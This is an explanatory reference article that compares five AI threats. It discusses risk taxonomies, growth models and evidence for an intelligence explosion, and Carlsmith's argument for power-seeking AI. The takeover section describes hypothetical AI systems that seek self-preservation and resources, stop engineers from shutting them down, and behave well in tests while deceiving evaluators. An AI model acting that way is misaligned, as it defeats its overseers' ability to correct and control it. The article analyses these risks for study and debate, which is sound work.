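# Five threats from AI compared: runaway intelligence, robotic takeover, civil discord, market chaos and cognitive decline

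## The five threats and what would make them distinct

Five threats dominate public discussion of what artificial intelligence (AI) might do to society. AI might improve itself beyond human reach. Machines might take control. AI might turn citizens against one another, throw markets into disorder, or leave people unable to think and work without it. Commentators usually call the first two long-term and the other three short-term, though warnings often combine them. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes a 2014 warning in which the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell imagined AI that outsmarts financial markets, out-invents human researchers and out-manipulates human leaders.

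The five threats are not necessarily distinct, since two of them could result from the same chain of causes, and a single threat could include several separate chains. This matters to anyone choosing safeguards, because a safeguard works by interrupting a chain of causes at some point.

### The five as chains of causes

Runaway intelligence, or an intelligence explosion, begins when AI systems take over AI research. Each generation helps build a better one, progress speeds up dramatically, and the people who test and supervise the systems fall behind. Harm comes later, from what the new systems do or what their owners do with them rather than from the speed-up itself, and it could reach everyone.

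In a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over decisions, and humans can no longer reverse it. Software could be enough, although the popular image involves robots. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) lists three conditions that could lead to a takeover: a misaligned goal (one that developers or users did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel's own term, loss of control, is broader and covers any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. For example, a program that engineers need a week to shut down would count as a loss of control even if it had not taken over.

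Civil discord can start when AI lets parties, governments and profiteers produce far more political messages and fake images, and target them better. Citizens then believe different things, or dislike each other simply for belonging to the other side (affective polarisation). This damages elections and public trust and, at worst, leads to political violence. Civil discord can also arise without propaganda. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the example of automation that causes mass unemployment, which in turn causes political instability.

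Market chaos is really a bundle.

- Trading programs that react to one another can push prices down within minutes (a flash crash), at the expense of whoever has to sell.
- Pricing programs can settle on high prices without anyone telling them to (algorithmic collusion), and customers pay.
- Many banks can come to depend on the same few suppliers of chips, cloud services and ready-trained models, so that one outage hits them all. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, that this supply chain is already concentrated.
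- Investors can bid up AI companies and then lose their nerve, a chain in which no AI system has to do anything at all.

Cognitive decline begins with offloading, or handing a mental task to a tool. The user stops practising, so the skill fades (deskilling) or, in a student, never forms. This harms the user and the patients, clients or passengers who rely on the user's judgement when the tool fails.

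The five threats are different kinds of thing. Runaway intelligence is a cause, takeover is an outcome, and cognitive decline is a harm that individuals suffer. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) criticizes most published lists for similarly mixing abstract harms with their causes and with the concrete ways they appear.

### "Long-term" and "short-term"

Researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" to describe more than time. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that the labels cover four scales, all matters of degree: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Writers also define the two terms on different scales. Miles Brundage, whose work they examined, defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" but long-term ones by how far AI would have to advance. As a result, readers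 often cannot tell whether "long-term" means distant, speculative or extreme.

As a result, people argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni denied that superhuman AI threatened humanity, and cited a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher Etzioni was answering, had never assumed such AI was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable it was to work on the problem at the time.

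Even as a guide to timing, the labels are out of date. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorted catastrophes by the power of the AI involved, using power as a proxy for time. Drawing on a 2017 survey of researchers, it gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 and tentatively dated a world-dominating system to 2100. As recently as July 2026, the UN panel expected AI agents (systems that take steps towards a goal) in the near term and self-improving AI only "over time", according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

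By November some forecasters were predicting much earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this a little below even, and reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. These forecasts may be wrong, but if they are roughly right, a "long-term" threat could arrive before today's pupils finish school, which is about how long it would take to find out what AI has done to their skills.

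That last comparison suggests that the labels mostly obscure the slow effects of systems already in use. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect these effects, and gave lasting inequality and shifting norms of privacy as examples. Cognitive decline belongs with them because the tools exist now and any damage builds up over years.

The World Internet Conference proposes two scales, urgency and potential consequences. These are better than the labels "short-term" and "long-term" because a threat can score high on one scale and low on the other. Urgency depends on the harm already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time is left to intervene. Potential consequences depend on reach, duration and reversibility.

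### How published schemes sort the five

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) is the largest effort to reconcile the dozens of existing classifications of AI risk. It pools 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them in two ways. The first is by type of hazard or harm, with 24 subdomains. The second is by cause, which covers who acts (a human, an AI system, or some mixture), whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it comes before or after deployment.

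The causal classification separates risks that share a name. A government's propaganda campaign is human and intentional, while a recommendation program that divides its audience in pursuit of clicks is neither, yet both contribute to civil discord. "Timing" here means whether a risk arises before or after deployment, not how soon it might occur. An intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside a company before any product went on sale, which would make it a pre-deployment risk, a category that covers only 13% of the catalogued risks. Finance has no subdomain. The closest is multi-agent risk, which includes collusion and cascading failures and appears in just 7% of the frameworks. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks, so their database cannot show whether one threat contributes to another.

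*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) offers a much simpler scheme. Analysts already distinguished misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, from accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. The paper adds a third category, structure, where technology can change incentives so that harm follows even though nobody abuses it and nothing breaks. Its example is the fatal crash of a self-driving Uber car in 2018. The car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. More careful engineers might have helped, but the commercial pressure would have remained.

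This scheme makes the best sense of cognitive decline, where typically no one is malicious and the tool works as advertised. However, its accident class is so broad that it includes both a takeover and a car crash. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also points out that structural risks overlap with the other two classes, as the Uber case suggests.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives takeover more space. It names four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, an AI race between companies or states, organisational accidents, and rogue AIs, which are dangerous because of their own goals. This separates takeover from ordinary accidents, but only by dividing it among the four categories. Besides AIs going rogue, people could lose control because someone deliberately releases an uncontrolled agent, rivals under pressure hand decisions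 to AI, or a laboratory leaks a dangerous system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, meaning risks from widespread deployment. It classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside invented facts and faulty code. It describes a dramatic speed-up from AI doing AI research as one possible course for capabilities up to 2030, but does not give it a section among the risks.

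| Threat | Slattery and colleagues | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway intelligence | Dangerous capabilities | Structure, if rivalry drives it | No heading; closest is AI race | Capability scenario | Catastrophic and existential |
| Takeover | AI pursuing its own goals | Accident | Mainly rogue AIs | Malfunctions | Catastrophic and existential |
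| Civil discord | Polluted information; disinformation and influence | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use | Information integrity |
| Market chaos | Multi-agent risks | Accident or structure | No heading | No section | Critical systems |
| Cognitive decline | Overreliance; loss of human agency | Structure | AI race (dependence on AI) | Systemic risks | Social cognition and structural |

Some of these placements are inferences, especially in the column for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who did not discuss all five threats. The market row is the thinnest because only the World Internet Conference's scheme gives finance an obvious place, and it covers banks' shared suppliers but not trading programs. That scheme is also the only one to put runaway intelligence and takeover in one category, because both could end in harm too severe to undo. Other schemes sort threats by area of life. The UN panel's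 preliminary report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), has separate domains for the economy, for information and democracy, and for individual flourishing and autonomy.

Sorting threats into categories does not settle which of them are distinct. Chin comes closer to what a decision-maker needs by matching remedies to each attribute of a risk, such as identity checks on customers for deliberate harm and analysis of what failed for unintended harm. Chin also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, which matters to the dispute over whether smaller harms could accumulate into a catastrophe.

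### A test for telling threats apart

None of these schemes was designed to decide whether two threats are distinct, so the test here is this reference's own. It has a precedent in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), which separates the mechanisms that start a disaster because they need not share causes or safeguards, and which rejects the idea that mechanisms merge just because they interact. The test puts three questions to any pair of threats:

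1. Could one happen if the other were prevented?
2. Would a remedy for one leave the other in place?
3. Would evidence against one weaken the case for the other?

If two threats are fully distinct, the answers are yes, yes and no in either order. Both orders matter because the answers can change when the threats are swapped. If blocking A also stops B, but blocking B doesn't stop A, then B is probably a later stage in A's causal chain.

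AI-aided fraud and biased hiring software are not among the five threats. In AI-aided fraud, a criminal clones a voice and talks someone into giving up money or a password. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation has recorded such messages, in the voices of senior officials, since April 2025. Biased hiring software is trained on an employer's past decisions that favoured one group, and it gives everyone else lower scores.

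Voice-cloning fraud and a biased hiring program are distinct problems. Ending the fraud would not change which applicants the program rejects, and fixing the program would not protect anyone from a cloned voice. The remedies also have little in common. Calling back on a known number stops the fraudster, while the employer has to compare scores across groups and change the data or the software. Evidence that hardly anyone falls for cloned voices would be good news about fraud but would not affect the case against the hiring program.

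The third question is useful only for evidence about a link that belongs to one chain in particular. Proof that hardly anybody uses AI, for example, would weaken the cases for almost any two AI threats. There is some reason to expect the more specific evidence to exist. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues the causal arguments in three debates about AI risk and finds that each divides on a different issue: the debate over existential risk on emergence versus design, another on continuity versus rupture, and the third partly on what counts as a genuine relationship.

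### The kinds of evidence

Theory, including the mathematics of how fast research could accelerate, shows what follows from a set of premises but not whether the premises are true. Laboratory tests show what an AI model or robot can do, or tends to do, in a setting that researchers built. In experiments with people, researchers give AI to some participants and not to others, which isolates its effect on a belief or skill for as long as they keep measuring. Simulations run trading or pricing programs in an artificial market, where a crash loses no real money and the result depends on rules the researchers wrote. Observation covers what has already happened in elections, workplaces, price records and incident reports, usually with several possible causes that are hard to separate. Expert judgement can cover threats that have no track record yet, but most of it can't be checked until the forecast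 date has passed.

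## Models of runaway intelligence and the measurements behind them

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

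Good's argument skips a step, because even if every machine could design a better successor, progress could still slow down, since each improvement might take more work to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise this objection against Good by name in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The objection is strong because many technologies behave this way. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed more and more researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

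The research organisation Forethought works through a small example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make the software efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same computers. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, two researchers finish in six weeks, and the third doubling comes sooner still. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

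### The growth equation

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe innovation in a whole economy:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software. If A doubles, developers can get the same performance from half the compute. The left side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises, and L is the amount of research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another.

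The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left side into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

With β at 0.5, for example, the same researchers achieve only half the growth rate once the software is four times as good. (The full equation has a constant that sets the units, which makes no difference to the argument.)

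As long as people do the research, L depends on hiring, and growth tails off if hiring stops. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, a different number that crosses 1 at the same point.)

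Each time A doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. In the cases below, λ stays at 0.6 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for the recent pace of software progress.

| β | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 5.0 months | 11.5 months | 75 months |
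| 0.6 | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.9 months | 1.3 months | 26 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. This takes a little over two years if β is 0.4 and more than six if β is 0.75. With β at 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, so in theory infinitely many would fit into about 35 months, including the first. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this to happen. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, because software will run into computational and physical limits.

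The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but the pace depends on the difference between λ and β, not their ratio. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, r is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last instead of 87%, and the 35 months become 67.

None of these symbols represents an AI system's goals. Progress could run away even if every system did exactly what its developers asked, and slow progress wouldn't prevent a misaligned system from doing harm. This is one reason to treat runaway intelligence and takeover as separate mechanisms.

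### Estimates of r

AI does not yet do all AI research, so estimates of r come from years when people did the work. If software has improved at a steady rate, growth in research labour must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In that case r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research labour. If software quality doubles three times while research labour doubles twice, r is 1.5.

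Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made such estimates in 2025 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, all on the explosive side of 1, but the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval lies wholly above 1 only for language models, at 1.1 to 3.2, and the widest of the three intervals runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

Ho and Whitfill have serious doubts about their own data. They used academic publishing as a stand-in for research labour, which misses ideas that cross from one field to another. Language models, for example, depend on a technique called residual connections that owes much to computer vision. For software quality, they had only an average growth rate, not yearly data. When they instead used OpenAI's staff numbers and computing budget to measure research effort, they estimated r at just under 1.

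They also doubt the equation itself, because Jones wrote it for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would multiply the workforce many times over. With enough researchers, the equation allows unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments would still take time to run.

These doubts affect Chan and colleagues' calculation that, if nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than two and a half times as fast. Ho and Whitfill consider a λ above 1 unrealistic, and say λ and β can't be estimated reliably on their own from the data, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. If λ is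 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years instead, which would give governments twice as long to respond. Software would also have to become roughly a million times better to reach that speed, rather than a few hundred times.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) shows how much judgement can go into a single value of r. It starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusts it five times:

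- up to 2.8, because better training produces smarter systems and not just more of them
- up to 4, to include improvements made after a model's main training run
- down to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing
- down to 1.7, because past researchers could exploit ever larger computers
- down to 1.2, because the easiest improvements will be gone by the time AI takes over

Forethought's final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. From this and other inputs, it estimates a roughly 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers. That caution seems right, because any one of the five adjustments could have moved r across the threshold.

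Ho returned to the subject in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. His best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. Earlier estimates of r had assumed a threefold fall. Faster progress from the same researchers means a higher r, so Ho's estimate makes an explosion more likely.

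But Ho also thinks that much of the progress came from sources other than new algorithms, such as better training data and larger training runs, which some algorithms need to deliver their full benefit. In one set of experiments, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in small training runs, and 26 times less in runs thirty times as large. If companies had stopped buying computers, much of that gain would never have appeared, yet the usual estimates credit it to researchers. On balance, Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, though he does not rule it out.

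The theory requires a measure of how efficiently AI systems run, because the size of an automated workforce depends on it. The existing estimates, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, instead measure how efficiently the systems are trained. The two have probably improved together, but nobody knows whether r is the same for both.

### Compute, data and time

Chan and colleagues list three frictions besides the diminishing returns that r describes: limited compute and data, research tasks that are hard for AI, and steps that inherently take time.

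Compute has been the most debated factor. One estimate is that OpenAI alone has enough compute to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, assuming that expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. However, researchers test ideas by training models, and these automated researchers would compete for the same machines.

Whether software progress can lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, researchers can make up for missing compute by choosing their experiments better. If it is below 1, compute limits useful research effort, and adding researchers eventually achieves nothing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that in this second case an explosion is possible only if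 improvements get easier to find as software gets better. They find this implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in those years, so they could see how far the companies shifted from staff to compute. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute would not be a bottleneck.

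They then tried a second version based on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best model. This number may matter most because ideas that work in small models often fail in large ones. Such experiments get more expensive as the best models grow. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

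So the same 27 data points support both answers, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute in every company and every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong.

Ho and Whitfill considered a case in between, with an elasticity of exactly 1. In this case, adding researchers always helps, but it helps less if compute doesn't grow. They used OpenAI's spending to estimate compute's contribution to research at about two-thirds, which cuts r to a third of its value and brings all of their estimates below 1. Forethought corrected for the same problem much more mildly, lowering its figure from 4 to 3. With the larger cut, Forethought's estimate would also have fallen below 1. Much of the disagreement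 over whether an explosion is possible therefore depends on the size of this correction.

Progress could still be fast even with a compute bottleneck. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Tom Davidson of Forethought, considers an elasticity of about 0.83, just low enough for compute to be a bottleneck. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress at most about 30-fold. Progress at 30 times today's pace would still be an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense of a dramatic speed-up.

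Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This works because a computer can check the answers quickly, as it can in much AI research. It is harder in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow or expensive experiment.

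Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration could be lopsided, with AI improving much faster at optimising algorithms than at the broader work that most of the economy depends on. They also expect progress to come in short spurts. If software already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress then depends on the parts that AI has not learned to improve. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation advances fast enough to overcome such obstacles, but they have no data on which research tasks will stay hard.

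The last friction is the time it takes to train a new model, which can't help with research until it is ready. A large training run can take three months or more. The growth equation leaves out this delay, but Ord includes it by modelling progress as a series of rounds, and calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds have a minimum length, only a limited number fit into a year, so software can't become infinitely good by a fixed date, no matter how much each round adds.

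For that to happen, the rounds would have to keep shrinking towards zero. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. If AI could double the speed of computers in two years, the faster computers would need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and infinitely many doublings would be complete after four years. Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to shrink like this. He thinks it more plausible that growth speeds up while AI takes over the work and shortens the rounds, then settles at a steady but much higher rate, and finally levels off. Companies can also shorten the wait for improvements by updating an existing model between large training runs, though Chan and colleagues don't know how far this can go.

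### The threshold for a self-sustaining loop

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress would speed up without any growth in staff or compute. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stronger, mathematical case in which capabilities become infinite in finite time.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In past models, each doubling of training compute came with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling software efficiency has the same effect. They also take the return to research as 1 (doubling research inputs doubles software efficiency), because both have roughly tripled each year. On these assumptions, the loop sustains itself if each doubling of software efficiency also doubles research productivity, which is a productivity gain of roughly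 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make the company's research at least 15% more productive.

The actual figure was probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain.

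This is the most direct test so far of whether a runaway has begun, but the result depends heavily on the return to research. If software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as Ho believes, rather than threefold, the return roughly doubles and the threshold drops to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of input is producing less progress than assumed, and the threshold should be higher.

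The 9% is also an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues believe that each point now helps researchers more than it used to, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So the average could be below the threshold even if the latest models have crossed it. Chan and colleagues also say that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably getting close. They cite the same calculation, though, so their agreement is not independent support.

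### What AI companies have measured

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Most of the figures below come from the companies themselves.

| Measurement | Result | Bears on | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | Low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Extent of automation | Chan and colleagues |
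| Research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 | Extent of automation | Chan and colleagues |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to mid-2026 | Research productivity, loosely | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Workers' own estimates of their speed-up | 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers; about 4 times at Anthropic | Research productivity | Cunningham and colleagues |
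| How often Claude's research decisions beat those of human researchers | 50% for 2025 models; 64% in April 2026 | Quality of AI research labour | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Length of task that AI can complete | Doubling about every 3 months since 2024, against every 7 before | Capability | Chan and colleagues |

None of these measures r. Anthropic's figures on code and supervised work show how close AI is to doing all the research, and r begins to matter only once it does. The figures are little help in predicting what would happen after that, because progress could still slow down if improvements got harder quickly enough.

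AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up research much. If coding takes 40% of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still needs the other 60%, so it finishes less than twice as fast. If the remaining time is mostly spent waiting for experiments, adding more AI coders won't help. Counts of merged lines can also overstate AI's contribution if it writes longer code.

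The rise from 1% to 26% in five months is more informative, because it covers whole pieces of work rather than typing. But according to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people could solve in hours or days.

Productivity estimates come closer to measuring the feedback loop, because Cunningham and colleagues compared them with their 15% threshold. Most are self-reported, though, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. An influential 2025 study found that AI made experienced programmers less productive, but the tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is a poor guide to today's models.

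Capability scores and task lengths reflect everything companies put in, including more compute, staff and money. A faster rise could mean that AI has begun to speed up its own development, or that companies spent more. Researchers have to subtract the contribution of compute before they can learn anything about r from the index, but reliable estimates of training compute have been scarce since 2024.

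A rising growth rate also doesn't show that progress is heading for the mathematical kind of explosion. Ord gives the example of a capability measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would outgrow any exponential without ever becoming infinite. Even an infinite score on task length would mean only that a system never fails at the kinds of task in the test. It might still be poor at learning on the job or having original ideas.

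OpenAI's 100-fold figure is relevant to r because computing power devoted to AI researchers is part of research effort. But outsiders would need to know what fraction of the research budget this computing power represents and how fast the company's algorithms improved over the same six months to use the figure. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish both, along with the share of technical advances that AI produced. Ord wants companies to report their generation times.

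Better accounts would not settle the dispute over compute, because companies that buy more computers usually hire more people too, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing what they discover. But an idea may work differently in the largest models, and only a few companies could afford to test it there.

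## Arguments that machines could take control, with or without robots

An intelligence explosion would produce very capable AI systems, but capability alone would not turn them against people. The argument that AI could take control depends on the systems' goals, the behavior those goals produce, and how far developers can shape both.

### From goals to power

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a program whose goal is to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but it would not start trying to win or to reduce poverty, even after learning what people mean by "good". The thesis only concerns what is possible, and intelligence could still tend to come with certain goals in practice.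 It is therefore a reason not to assume that a sufficiently intelligent system would be benevolent, but it doesn't show that the system would be dangerous.

The danger comes from a second idea, instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals can make the same intermediate steps useful. Building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, Bostrom lists five such steps: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. OpenAI saw a simple example of this convergence when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. It rewarded them only for hiding or finding, yet both learned to seize the blocks and ramps in the arena, because the team that controlled them usually won.

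Carlsmith uses the example of an electricity grid to distinguish ordinary malfunction from power-seeking. Suppose an AI system is meant to supply electricity to two towns but supplies only one during certain storms. This harms the town that loses power but threatens nobody else. The system becomes much more dangerous if it hacks into other computers to plan its deliveries, or stops engineers from taking it off the grid.

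One objection is that most people don't spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that for most of them it isn't worth the effort. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system with unusual abilities might have many opportunities to gain power with that little effort.

A better objection is that training could produce systems that never consider seizing power, since developers will penalise any attempt they see. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen, and calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim, not a logical truth. But he expects such training to be difficult, because the system would have to understand how power could help it and consistently ignore this when making plans.

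The remaining step concerns training, in which developers of modern AI search through a huge number of possible systems for one that scores well on some measure of behaviour, rather than writing goals into it. Several different goals can produce the same score, so a system might learn to pursue the score itself, or something that usually went along with it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds a precondition to Carlsmith's argument, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Such a system could behave well in tests for as long as misbehaving would get it retrained. It would have to care about what happens after the tests and deceive people who are looking for deception, so Carlsmith is unsure how common this would be.

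### Carlsmith's estimate

In his report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. They concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that make plans and understand how power would affect them. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

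| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways, doing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
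| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the overall estimate the most. Carlsmith was unsure about the third premise because ordinary testing should reveal many problems, and because penalising power-seeking during training might do a lot to prevent it. On the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is very far from the defeat of humanity. He expected governments and companies to react to damage on that scale, though not necessarily well enough.

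In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but left the individual figures in the report unchanged. He had never treated them as precise. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

Part of the 2021 estimate reflects doubt about whether such systems would exist. Anyone who is now sure that they will, and that companies will want them, can drop the first two figures. The other four multiply to 9.9%. The third figure may also need to change. Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety, and there would be far less time if the systems arrived this decade.

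### Problems with multiplying the steps

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives the right answer only if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, and people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose safety is equally likely to be a hard problem or an easy one. If it is hard, each of three premises has an 80% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, each premise has a 45% chance, and multiplying these gives 9%. But the premises tend to be true together, so the chance that all three are true is actually 26%. Someone who learned that the first was true should raise their estimate for the second from 45% to 72%.

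The method also covers only one route. Carlsmith calls his result a lower bound because a company might release a dangerous system by accident, or a less sophisticated system might seek power. If three independent routes each had a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 14%.

Critics also dispute whether takeover or safety is the outcome that requires many conditions to hold. Suppose good safety methods, careful companies and a competent government response each have an 80% chance, independently of one another. If any one of them is enough to prevent a takeover, the risk is below 1%. If all three are necessary, it is 49%. Carlsmith tried rewording his premises as reasons for optimism and still got about a 95% chance of safety, but the reworded version kept the assumption that a takeover is prevented if any one of the original premises is false. Whether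 that assumption is true is a factual question that rewording cannot settle.

Using fewer steps, however, can hide conditions that a longer list would expose. Carlsmith's three-premise version also came to about 5%, though he admitted he had grown used to his original numbers.

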